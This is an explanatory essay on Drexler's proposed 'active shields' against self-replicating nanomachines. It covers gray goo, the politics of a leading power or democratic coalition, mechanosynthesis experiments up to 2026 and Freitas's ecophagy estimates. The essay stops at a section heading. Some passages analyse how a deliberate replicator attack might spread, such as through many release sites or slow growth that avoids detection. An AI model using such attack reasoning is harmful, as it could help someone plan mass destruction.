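# Active shields, global nanotechnology defence and the origins of the singleton idea

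## What danger were active shields meant to stop?

An active shield is a hypothetical automated defence that detects hostile self-replicating machines and acts against them. K. Eric Drexler proposed such shields in his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* to stop machines smaller than bacteria that copy themselves out of common materials, a danger he described in the same book. Other writers extended the proposal to a nanotechnology immune system, a network of active shields spread throughout the Earth's environment. Somebody would have to control such a network, and the argument over who should do so is part of the background to two later ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for one action, usually taken with the help of advanced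 AI, that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's prospects, for example by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI.

### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler started from the living cell, where ribosomes read instructions from a strand of RNA and build proteins to match. Programmable construction with molecules therefore already happens in nature, but cells can build only with the materials that evolution gave them. Drexler imagined a machine called an assembler that would not have this limit. It would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded where its program directed. In 1986 he wrote that assemblers "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", a line that the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* repeats. He did not mean that they could make everything, and he rejected the notion of a "universal assembler" for any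 possible object when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed him around 2015 for a short investigation of the field.

Chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation* contains a rough design. It has a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, made of about a million atoms in all. A device behind the box reads a tape, as early automatic machine tools read punched paper, and the tape controls where the arm moves and which molecular tool is on its tip. Conveyors bring in fuel and raw material, and the arm adds atoms, singly or in small groups, to the workpiece in front of it.

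Drexler put an assembler's working speed at a million atoms a second. He pointed out that a fast enzyme already processes almost a million molecules a second, and that small limbs, such as an insect's wings, move faster than large ones. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could swing about fifty million times as often. A million movements a second would be as slow for it as one arm movement a minute is for a person.

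A replicator combines an assembler with everything it needs to copy the whole system: more arms to hold the work, a tape reader, chemical processors, a simple computer, and a tape with instructions for copying all of these and the tape itself. Drexler put the total at fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, building a copy would take 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide under good conditions.

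A network of robot factories could in principle copy itself without nanotechnology, and Drexler discussed that case too. But a factory that copies itself has to make its own electronic chips and every other part, which keeps it huge. A molecular replicator can be small because its parts are atoms, which it does not have to make.

### Why copying changes the scale

Drexler asked his readers to picture one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. If only the original machine did any copying, it would turn out 36 copies in ten hours, and after a century the pile would amount to a respectable speck. But every copy also copies itself. Starting from one machine, the number after *t* seconds is

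N(t) = 2^(t/1000)

A population that doubles every 1,000 seconds doubles 36 times in ten hours, so one machine becomes 2^36, or 68,719,476,736, which matches the book's "over 68 billion". Drexler claimed that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

A calculation confirms his figures. If all of a replicator's billion atoms are carbon, it weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and a ton of replicators contains about 5 × 10^19 machines. The population passes that number at the 66th doubling, after about eighteen hours. It passes the mass of the Earth at the 138th, after about 38 hours. The replicators could not keep doubling for that long, because they would run out of raw material, energy and room first, as bacteria do. The example shows how quickly they could grow from an unnoticeable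 quantity to an obvious one.

Even if a late defence destroyed 99.9 percent of a population that doubles every 1,000 seconds, the population would recover in ten doublings, or less than three hours. Drexler therefore wanted a defence in place before an attack came. Real replicators might spread far more slowly than the ones he imagined, and Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, later calculated some of the limits.

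Replicators multiply at the same rate whether they are useful or harmful. A replicator that can copy itself in 1,000 seconds can build something else of its own size just as fast, and a ton of replicators can build a ton of other goods. Drexler wrote that, with the right design, an assembler system and a replicator would differ only in their programming. He described assemblers growing a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day, with almost no human labour. Anyone equipped to produce goods this way would therefore already have most of what they needed to make a weapon.

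### Accident and attack

"Gray goo" is the common name for replicators that spread without control and consume living things. In chapter 11 Drexler argued that early replicators could beat modern organisms because they would be built from better devices, just as transistors beat vacuum tubes. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He wrote that such machines could easily be too small, tough and quick to stop, at least if people had not prepared.

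A disaster of this kind could start if someone lost control of a machine meant for peaceful work or released one designed to spread. Drexler worried about both in 1986. He concluded from gray goo that humanity had to prevent certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers, and he also described states waging a sort of germ warfare with programmable, computer-controlled "germs".

Accidental runaway replication came to seem less likely as engineers thought about how a factory would work. A runaway replicator would have to live on whatever it found outdoors and move around without supervision, and a manufacturer needs neither ability. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, recalled that his original book had already explained why sensibly designed replicators would depend on specially prepared materials. He had since concluded that tiny self-replicating machines were unnecessary.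 His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, analysed desktop-sized factories instead, and he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for such factories again in 2004. By the time of Open Philanthropy's investigation, Drexler held that gray goo could not arise by accident and would require deliberate design.

In the same 2006 text he blamed the public's fear of ravenous "nanobots" on a misreading of *Engines of Creation*. He is only partly right, because although popular culture did turn a possibility into a certainty, the 1986 book itself contains the images of dust and pollen and the warning about accidents.

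Manufacturers can design replicators that are unable to feed on natural materials, but a weapon-maker can restore that ability. Drexler compared the resulting danger with that of nuclear arms. Devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, whereas replicators able to destroy all life could start from a single speck of ordinary elements. Controls on uranium work because it is scarce and hard to process, so they would be difficult to apply to replicators.

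States could also exploit assemblers without releasing any gray goo. Drexler expected engineers to practise "design-ahead", finishing designs for machines before anyone could build them. The first state with working assemblers could then produce an arsenal from those designs with unprecedented speed. It could copy existing weapons in better materials and in enormous numbers. Drexler thought the subtler uses were worse in one respect, because nanomachines could help a government to infiltrate, seize and rule "a territory or a world", while a bomb can only blast things. Surveillance devices could fill the human environment, and a state with automated labour would no longer need its people as workers. He concluded that an oppressive state must not take the lead in the coming breakthroughs.

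An accident with molecular manufacturing would threaten everyone, so every government has a reason to help prevent one, and rules for safe design might be enough. But if someone could gain by attacking with the technology, the order in which states acquire it also matters. Drexler and Phoenix both told Open Philanthropy that other risks of molecular manufacturing were more likely than gray goo and would very probably arrive sooner. Open Philanthropy's own list included cheap mass production of weapons, new kinds of drones, and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Phoenix raised the possibility of an arms race, or of one nation using force to stop another from getting the technology. Phoenix also thought that somebody would probably try to make gray goo one day. A defence against deliberately released replicators would have to work against an intelligent opponent, and it would also be a military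 asset for whoever ran it.

### The state of the technology in 2026

No assembler exists in 2026, and scientists still dispute whether anyone could build one. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a retrospective essay, says Drexler predicted that assemblers would arrive by 2016.

Experimenters have made progress on the first step, mechanosynthesis, which means forming chemical bonds by mechanically moving the reacting parts into position. The most advanced published work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. A scanning tunnelling microscope ordinarily moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, but the company uses one to move a flat silicon chip over molecules that stand upright on a surface. Each molecule serves as both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool for changing it. When the chip comes close enough, a pair of carbon atoms at the end of the molecule bonds to it, then breaks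 away from the molecule as the chip draws back.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) arranged nine such pairs, 18 carbon atoms in all, in an X. They also added carbon to carbon already in place, producing four-atom chains. Depending on the step, between 84 and 97 percent of attempts gave the intended product, at 4 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion experiment on bare silicon, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and they could aim for a particular arrangement over no more than about five steps in a row. A redesigned tool for removing silicon atoms then worked in all 163 trials.

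These results are impressive surface chemistry, but they are very far from a replicator. At 93 percent reliability, the yield for placing a single carbon pair, a run of a hundred steps would be free of errors about once in 1,400 tries. Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms. The microscope's operators can inspect each step and sometimes repair a mistake, so they could do better than these yields imply, but the work is also slow. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* describes an experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an automated microscope took more than 25 hours and about 900 moves to arrange 37 molecules. At roughly a minute a move, a billion moves would take about 1,900 years, compared with Drexler's 1,000 seconds.

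Sympathetic observers are also cautious about the experiments. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), an account for general readers, says that Drexler's vision "remains far from reality" and notes that the Cowie preprint had not yet passed peer review. Cryonics supporters hope that molecular repair will one day revive people frozen after death, so it is unsurprising that Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary in a cryonics newsletter, takes a warm view of the experiments. It too says, however, that they do not amount to a molecular assembler.

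Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, made the argument over feasibility famous when he attacked Drexler's ideas between 2001 and 2003. Smalley objected that a tool for single atoms would need too many "fingers" to fit into the space around a reaction, and that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, only tools that carry a reactive group to the right place. The Ottawa experiments support him, at least for a few reactions on cold silicon, but they do not settle whether anyone could build a whole factory this way. A committee of the US National Research Council examined that larger question in 2006 and reached no conclusion. It found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, as Open Philanthropy noted, but it did not trust them as a forecast of what real systems could do.

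Later reviewers place the difficulty at about the same point. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, set out five stages: mechanosynthesis of any kind, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers, and a first object large enough to see. Although he was an enthusiast who planned his own experiments, he called assemblers significantly more controversial than motors, which nobody had yet made by mechanosynthesis. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the wider scientific community as extremely doubtful of Drexler's assembler designs. The 2026 experiments belong to the first of Rintamaki's stages and perhaps the start of the second.

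### Where the discussion took place

Most of the people who debated active shields agreed with Drexler that molecular nanotechnology was feasible and went on to discuss its consequences. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for the technology, and its conferences and publications gave people a place to discuss it. On Usenet, a system of public discussion boards older than the web, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall moderated the newsgroup sci.nanotech, where engineers and amateurs analysed designs and dangers in detail.

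The Extropians mailing list, which began in the early 1990s, covered wider topics: life extension, artificial intelligence, space settlement and the politics of all three. Many of its members were libertarians and distrusted any plan to give a government a worldwide police force. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote there, as did the economist Robin Hanson. In 1997 members had their own word, "nanopower", for a state or group with working molecular nanotechnology, and they argued about what the first one would do to the others.

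## What did Drexler propose in Engines of Creation?

Drexler set out his defence in two chapters near the end of *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", describes the dangers and a technical defence against them, and chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival", deals with the politics of getting that defence built. In their 2004 survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators, though they trace the fear of runaway machines back to the 1910s.

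Drexler's argument is roughly that nobody can stop the research, so some group will be the first to build assemblers. For a while, that group will be far ahead of everyone else. He argues that it should use this time to keep dangerous replicators locked away while it develops an automated defence that will still work when its rivals have assemblers too.

### Why he thought a halt would fail

Chapter 12 considers several ways of stopping the research. A scientist who thinks the work too dangerous can refuse to do it, but others will carry on. Campaigners can persuade a country to ban it, but the ban binds only that country. Because campaigners have most influence in democracies, Drexler feared that they would let governments that ignore their citizens take the lead.

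A worldwide treaty would avoid that problem if governments could check that everyone was obeying it. This would be harder than counting missile silos, because work on molecular machines would look much like ordinary chemistry, biotechnology and microelectronics, and a small laboratory could do it. The remaining option was for one power to suppress the research everywhere by force, which in 1986 would have meant subduing countries with nuclear weapons.

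Drexler returned to the subject in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book written with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. In its twelfth chapter, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, they argued that a partly successful campaign against nanotechnology research would be worse than a failed one. Moderate success would push research out of public universities and into corporate and military laboratories. Greater success would leave only secret military programmes, and a "truly amazing" success would leave only those of the most repressive states.

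The following chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, supports this with the history of the atomic bomb. A second country built the bomb 49 months after the first, and three more did so in the next fifteen years, even though every weapon needed large quantities of exotic material. Assemblers would need no such material, and a high-school student built a scanning tunnelling microscope for a science fair in the 1980s.

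The nuclear record supports Drexler's argument less than the book suggests. In 1991 he and his co-authors counted at least seven countries that had detonated nuclear devices and two more that were probably close to having them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026, so controls and diplomacy have slowed the spread a great deal since the early years. Drexler could reply that these measures worked because uranium is hard to enrich. His argument shows that a permanent halt is unlikely, but it does not rule out delay. In chapter 12 he included selective delay among the measures that could help, provided that people used the time to build a defence.

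### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

Drexler called whoever is ahead when assemblers arrive the "leading force". Design-ahead would let this group use its lead to build hardware quickly, and it could also use its assemblers to make better computers and better assemblers. In "Tactics for the Assembler Breakthrough", a section of chapter 11, he wrote that a careful leading force could keep the details of the first assemblers secret for a time, and could let other people benefit from the assemblers without giving them a machine that can build anything.

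Drexler proposed the limited assembler, a machine with built-in restrictions. It might make only one product, or be unable to copy itself. A factory could use limited assemblers to make computers or building materials, and a thief who stole one could make nothing else with it. The 1991 book developed the idea into a regulatory scheme that divided nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once an experimental device had passed inspection, special-purpose systems could make it cheaply and in quantity, so the public would have little reason to break the rules. Merkle, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, told Drexler and his co-authors that regulators should concentrate on self-replication, since devices that cannot copy themselves need only the usual laws.

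Researchers would still want to experiment with unrestricted assemblers, and developing a defence would require such experiments. Drexler's solution was the sealed assembler laboratory. In chapter 11 he imagined a thumb-sized computer accessory containing assemblers, a computer, and barriers that destroy the contents if anything tries to break in or out. The user sends instructions through the plug and watches the results on a screen. The walls let information through but block every molecule the assemblers make.

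The small scale makes this more plausible than it first sounds. A few cubic microns would be enough room for many experiments, as *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* points out, and a wall one centimetre thick is ten thousand times as thick as a one-micron machine is long. The equivalent for a person would be a wall about 17 kilometres thick. A static spark could incinerate the machine. The 1991 book also placed the laboratory away from the user. A researcher in Texas could run experiments at a facility in Maine. The facility would keep its customers' work as confidential as a Swiss bank would, and would answer to regulators for ensuring that only information left it.

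Information is also the weak point of the scheme, because a researcher could perfect a dangerous replicator's design inside a sealed laboratory and carry away the plans. The plans would be harmless only as long as nobody outside had an unrestricted assembler to build from them. Sealed laboratories therefore depend on limited assemblers, and both depend on the leading force's monopoly. Drexler did not expect the monopoly to last. He wrote that dangerous replicators would become easier to build as more people gained equipment and experience, and the world would then need a defence that did not rely on keeping anyone ignorant.

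### How the shield would work

Drexler called that defence an active shield. In "Tactics for the Assembler Breakthrough", he described it as a set of nanomachines that behave somewhat like white blood cells and can fight bacteria, viruses and dangerous replicators of every kind. He called it "active" "to distinguish it from a fixed wall". Unlike a wall, which protects what is behind it only until something gets through, an active shield would already be present wherever an attack might begin and would hunt for threats.

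Drexler did not give a detailed design for active shields. In the last section of chapter 11, "Is Success Possible?", he admitted that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. But a shield's purpose and his comparison with the immune system imply most of what it would have to do.

An active shield would first have to detect the intruding replicators. Because replicators multiply so fast, sensors would have to be close to every place where a colony could start, so the shield tends to extend over the whole environment. Immune cells deal with the same problem in the body by constantly patrolling the blood and tissues.

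A shield would also have to recognise its targets, leaving alone living things, licensed nanomachines and other parts of itself. The 1991 book mentions a similar but more modest device, an "ecosystem protector" for household pests that can tell a cockroach from a ladybird or a person. A cockroach is easier to identify than a weapon disguised by an intelligent enemy. The immune system recognises new germs by producing an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplying the ones that fit, but it still sometimes attacks the body's own tissue. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy emphasised the danger that a shield might make the same kind of mistake.

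A shield would respond by disabling the intruder or taking it apart, and by bringing in help, which Drexler stressed. An infection begins in one place with a few germs, but once the immune system has recognised it, the whole body's resources are available to fight it. A shield could likewise make more defenders at the site of an attack or bring them from elsewhere.

An active shield's components would also fail, and others would have to take over. Drexler discussed reliability in general in "Trustworthy Systems", an earlier section of chapter 11, where he relied on redundancy. If each of three units fails on one day in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three will be out of action on about one day in a million. Units with the same design error do not fail independently, so he recommended using different designs for the same task. This is sound advice against accidents, but it gives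 less assurance against an attacker than the calculation implies, because an attacker looks for a weakness that all the designs share.

Finally, designers would have to keep the shield up to date. Drexler wrote that designing a shield would mean "running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale". His model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had designed winning fleets for a war game. Engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would compete inside sealed laboratories, some building threats and others shields, restricted only by the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the laboratory walls. Designers could then test the surviving designs in Earthlike environments in space. The purpose was to find the minimum a defence needs to win reliably, and to produce a system that could protect human life and the biosphere from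 a handful of loose replicators.

This proposal has aged well as a method. People who defend computer networks also learn by attacking them, and an open contest would find more weaknesses than a closed committee. But many people would be inventing weapons against the shield, and they would know which ones had nearly worked.

### Why he expected the defence to win

In "Is Success Possible?", Drexler first argued from examples in biology and society. Cells use molecular machines to fight viruses, bodies use cells to fight bacteria, and societies have police and armies. Molecular defenders have survived a billion years of competition with molecular attackers. Drexler acknowledged that these defences often fail, but took their successes as proof that defence is possible in principle and saw no reason why assemblers should permanently favour the attacker.

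Drexler's comparison with the immune system doesn't show that a shield would be reliable enough. Natural selection has preserved species whose members survive infection often enough, and a species can survive an epidemic that kills a large part of its population. A shield that worked as well as a good immune system would stop nearly every threat but eventually fail, and the Earth has only one biosphere. Drexler knew he needed a better defence than nature's, and his other reasons are meant to show that one is possible.

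Drexler pointed out that a defender fights on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies, whichever technology the two sides use. Replicators would add to these advantages because a defender could make shield hardware in enormous quantities and have it in place before any attack, while an attacker working in secret would have to start small.

His boldest reason was the speed of automated design. In chapter 5 he had argued that electronic hardware could run something like a brain about a million times faster than neurons do. If the leading force used automated engineers of that speed for one year, it could base its shield on a million years' worth of engineering. In chapter 11 he therefore promises abundant hardware with designs based on "the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology". He thought this might be enough to explore the limits of what is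 physically possible and prepare for every threat within them.

Even a million years' worth of automated design could not replace trials in Earthlike environments. Automated engineers could calculate and simulate at full speed, and small molecular experiments might also go quickly, but these trials could not. A shield has to operate among soils, oceans and living creatures for decades without harming them, and the only way to confirm that it does is to wait. Drexler includes such trials in his plan but does not account for their length when he estimates the lead.

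His argument also depends heavily on AI. Without automated engineering, the leading force would have only the head start its human engineers could give it, perhaps a few years. A separate dispute began in 2001 over whether shields needed AI, and how much.

### One power, a coalition or a balance?

Drexler never says outright that a single state must dominate the world, and many of his readers would have disliked the idea. Whether his plan requires it anyway depends on what the attackers are allowed to have in "Is Success Possible?"

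Drexler wrote that the result of an open-ended arms race between powers with replicating assemblers would be hard to predict. But the leading force would probably gain a temporary, overwhelming military advantage before such a race could begin. If it doubted that it would win the race, it would likely use its strength "to ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". Active shields, like the police, would then face only what someone could collect in secret inside the territory they protected, rather than an enemy with the resources of half a continent.

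Drexler predicted that the leading force would do this, but he did not openly recommend it. His confidence in the shield nevertheless depends on it. If the leading force holds back and a rival catches up, the result is the arms race whose outcome he could not predict. The million-year lead would also disappear, because the rival would have its own automated engineers. Drexler's claim that defence will win therefore applies mostly to a defender that has already prevailed over its rivals. Between equals, only the advantages of home ground and early deployment would remain, and he did not argue that those would be enough.

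In chapter 12, Drexler considered a balance of power but did not trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union could stay in rough balance with unequal numbers of warheads because each had enough to destroy the other. But automated design and replicating factories would turn a small lead into a large one. Automated engineers working at a million times human speed would do about 2,700 years of work in a day, so falling even one day behind would be dangerous. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who later wrote on nanotechnology and international security, took a similar view in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives. He argued that nuclear explosives had produced a stalemate, but that rough equals with self-replicating production would each feel pressure to strike first if they could.

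The plan thus needs dominance, but several states could share it. In "Synthesizing a Strategy", also in chapter 12, Drexler identified the leading force with the democracies as a group, because they already led in most areas of science and technology. He wanted them to cooperate and to keep a lead large enough to let them be cautious. A group that is barely ahead will skip its safety tests. He had concluded in chapter 11 that an oppressive state must not take the lead, and a coalition of democracies was the obvious alternative in the last years of the Cold War.

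The second part of his strategy concerned the coalition's rivals, who would see it approaching a technology that could disarm them and might attack while they still could. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep their lead while threatening the Soviet bloc as little as possible, and to look for ways to cooperate with it on the shield. Shields suit cooperation better than most military projects because a shield against runaway replicators protects everyone under it, and no state gains from the destruction of the biosphere. A rival that helped design the shield would also know what it could do. But the rival would learn about assemblers too, and Drexler's first aim was for the democracies to stay ahead. He did not explain in any detail how to balance cooperation against keeping the lead.

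He was also rather vague about how the coalition would work internally. The country whose laboratory built the first assembler would be ahead of its allies as well as its enemies for a few weeks, and his plan requires that country to share. He didn't say who would control the shield once it was working. Its designers would have to keep improving it, so somebody would need the authority to do that, and this authority would outlast the temporary lead that created it.

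### A shield, a weapon and their owner

The glossary of *Engines of Creation* defines an active shield as a defensive system with "built-in constraints to limit or prevent its offensive use". Drexler wanted machines that could defend a country but not attack another. An army can do both, so neighbouring countries have to guess how it will be used.

Chapter 12 compares shields with the space weapons the United States was then planning under the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for shooting down nuclear missiles. A weapon in orbit that can destroy a missile in flight may also be able to destroy satellites, and a country protected from missiles can launch its own with less fear of retaliation. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to see the programme as a threat even if its purpose was defensive. Shields against replicators would be easier to accept if they could attack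 only replicators.

Two difficulties remain. First, other governments would need a technical way to verify that the constraints were real and that nobody could remove them by sending out new instructions. Permanent constraints are hard to guarantee if the shield accepts updates, but without updates it will fall behind new weapons. Second, the constraints apply only to the shield, not to the factories behind it. The leading force would still have unrestricted assemblers, automated engineers and an overwhelming military advantage, and could make whatever weapons it wanted. Even a harmless shield would not protect people from that force's government if it turned oppressive.

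Drexler took up this fear in "Power, Evil, Incompetence, and Sloth", the last section of chapter 12. The rest of his argument implies one reply, that refusing the power does not abolish it. Somebody will reach assemblers first, and people who distrust their own government too much to let it lead should ask which government they would prefer. His examples in chapter 11 suggest a second reply. He listed courts, which societies use against the power of other institutions, among the successful defences, and he hoped that institutions could continue to restrain one another and that AI systems could do the same.

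That is the reasoning of a constitutional democrat, and it gives the coalition he prefers a further purpose, since allies can watch each other. But courts restrain governments because neither side can overwhelm the other. Drexler's leading force has no outside equal, so all the restraint has to come from its own voters, courts and member states, at a time when new technology is changing how much a government needs its people.

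Drexler devoted the next two chapters to the danger of incompetence. Chapter 13 proposes better procedures for settling technical disputes, and chapter 14 describes a hypertext publishing system in which readers of a controversial document could see the best criticisms of it. He kept all of these chapters in the 2006 edition, when the people meant to guide the shield still lacked the tools he thought they would need. In a new introductory letter, he wrote that institutions for judging facts had fallen far behind the mass media, and that the Web, though it had realised much of the hypertext idea, still presented "knowledge and nonsense almost as equals".

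### What changed in 1991

In 1986 Drexler presented accidents and attacks as dangers of similar weight. Five years later, in *Unbounding the Future*, he and his co-authors wrote that a little care could prevent runaway accidents altogether, and that abuse was the chief danger. They called such an accident the "Star Trek scenario", after an episode in which "nanites" escape. It would require someone to spend years building a tough, omnivorous replicator and then trust a simple safety device to hold it back. They likened this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on the safety catch.

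Merkle told Drexler and his co-authors that a factory machine would waste time and energy if it lived off the land as a bacterium does, making all twenty amino acids for itself. Drexler and his co-authors added that a factory machine could no more escape and breed than a car could start refuelling itself from tree sap. Their book also described an imaginary company, Desert Rose Industries, whose factory could expand without self-replicating machines.

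This change removed one argument for a worldwide shield, since good design would deal with accidents. The risk of deliberate attack remained an argument for one, and the authors had become less confident on that point. They answered a clear yes when asking whether careful people could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" on whether the world could keep the peace.

The shield became a more distant and gradual project. Instead of a crash programme by the leading force, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes protective systems that would grow out of peaceful products. Ecosystem protectors would already be working outdoors, and medicine would have developed immune machines to hunt germs in the body. After several decades of such work, or a few years with help from smart machines, engineers might adapt both to fight new weapons. The chapter describes this as by far the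 hardest task in the book and says that failure could mean disaster. Regulation and arms control were mainly meant to provide time for this work.

A practical advantage of this route is that engineers would gain years of experience with machines that operate outdoors and distinguish friend from foe. Under the 1986 plan, they would have had to gain that experience quickly. This route would also spread the relevant skills among doctors, farmers and companies in many countries, so no single group would necessarily own the defence. But if the shield takes longer to build, regulation also has to hold for longer, and the authors assumed that someone would eventually get round it.

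They were less worried about terrorists. They argued that nerve gas is not difficult to make, yet governments had used it and terrorists had not, so terrorism need not be a primary concern as long as nanotechnology was harder to make than nerve gas. Four years later, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The attack refuted the assumption that small groups would leave such weapons to governments, though it did not show that a sect could build replicators.

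The authors also worried more about the people in charge than Drexler had in 1986. They warned that cheap manufacturing would make surveillance cheap, and that the watchers "often aren't very well watched". They quoted James C. Bennett, an entrepreneur and commentator, who wanted controls strong enough to keep nanotechnology from the power-hungry without creating an overbearing international regime.

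Their treatment of rivalry changed most. The Cold War was ending, and *Policy and Prospects* sketches four possible futures, none with a Soviet enemy in a leading role. In one, Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret, but Europe and the United States soon follow. All three have been at peace for decades and none is especially hostile. Even so, military planners find more and more ways for the leader to make a safe first strike, "lethal or nonlethal", against everyone else, and they find no adequate defence. For these planners, "Defenses seem possible in principle, but not in time". The scenario ends with the three powers negotiating and arming at the same time.

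In the hopeful future, the same three powers publish their results, work in each other's laboratories and can see what the others are doing, so secret programmes fall behind open ones. The industrial democracies "taken together, hold the decisive lead", and they use Cold War export controls to keep critical technology from the remaining dictators. Drexler and his co-authors kept the coalition of 1986, including its dominance over those outside it. They also saw that its members might start the arms race themselves, and the only protection they could offer was for the allies to begin working together before anyone had an assembler.

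## Could a worldwide nanotechnology immune system work?

Drexler argued for active shields mostly by analogy and gave few numbers. Whether a worldwide network of them could work depends largely on how fast replicators could consume living things and how soon somebody would notice. Freitas (2000) made a first attempt to calculate both in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He called the danger "ecophagy", the eating of the environment, and concluded that a watchful and well-prepared defence could stop it. He thanked Hall, Merkle, Phoenix and Yudkowsky for comments on his drafts, so Yudkowsky, who later wrote about pivotal acts, knew this calculation by 2000.

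### How fast replicators could spread

Freitas considered replicators built mainly from diamond-like carbon structures. Living matter would give them both carbon and fuel, whereas ordinary rock contains little of either. He estimated that all living things together contain 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon. Since living matter is about 23 percent carbon by weight, its total mass is roughly 5 × 10^15 kilograms.

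The simplest machine he could imagine digesting such varied food would have about 70 million atoms and would copy itself in about 100 seconds, a tenth of the time Drexler had assumed. If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the mass of replicators after *t* seconds is

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time. Starting from one machine of 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms, the replicators would use up the carbon in the biosphere after about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

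Freitas did not expect anything to happen that fast, because the formula leaves out several physical limits. Replicators have to travel, and very small machines can fly no faster than the wind carries them, about 10 metres a second. They would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release point. But an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites the time falls to six hours, and with a million to 40 minutes.

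Replicators also need the right elements. The published designs for diamond-like machinery contained far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and gathering enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A careful designer might find a design that needed less.

### Waste heat as an alarm

Freitas thought waste heat was a stricter limit. Using an estimate from Drexler, he assumed that replicators would release about 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of new machinery. A large population working quickly would warm the whole planet. The heat would reveal the attack and eventually spoil the replicators' food.

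He calculated the temperature by balancing the heat from replicators and sunlight against the heat that the Earth radiates into space. The shortest time for the last doubling that keeps the surface at or below temperature T is

t_last = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun)

Here E is the heat released during that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates (he used 0.97, the value for soot), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P_sun is the power of the absorbed sunlight. The model has no greenhouse effect, so without replicators its Earth has a temperature of about 281 kelvin, or 8 °C.

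| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees warmer) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 500 K (wood can ignite) | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |

Freitas's best-known figure, about 20 months, comes from the top row. It is the time an attack would need if it warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring. A faster attack would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Above 100 °C, living things would boil and the replicators could no longer use chemistry that depends on liquid water. The right-hand column applies to machines that waste almost no energy. Drexler had argued that these were possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design for one.

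Heat would limit only the later part of an attack. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators that can copy themselves in 100 seconds must not warm the Earth above 300 kelvin. They can multiply at full speed until they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of the biomass. They must then slow down, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

Freitas probably overestimates the time available. His times correspond to about 5 × 10^23 joules of heat in the last doubling, because he counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of biomass. But by his own figures, only 23 percent of the biomass would become replicators, and half of those would exist before the last doubling began. That reduces the heat to about 6 × 10^22 joules. (Burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules.) The correction shortens his times by a factor of nearly nine, so 20 months becomes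 a little over two. An existing defence could still respond in that time, but nobody could count on inventing one.

An attacker could also have the replicators work slowly enough to cause no noticeable warming. Freitas pointed out that forests and oceans would then replace some of the biomass the replicators consumed. To outpace regrowth, the replicators would have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass a year. An attack at this pace would take years, and people could find the machines by sampling soil, water and air.

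### Replicators that grow out of sight

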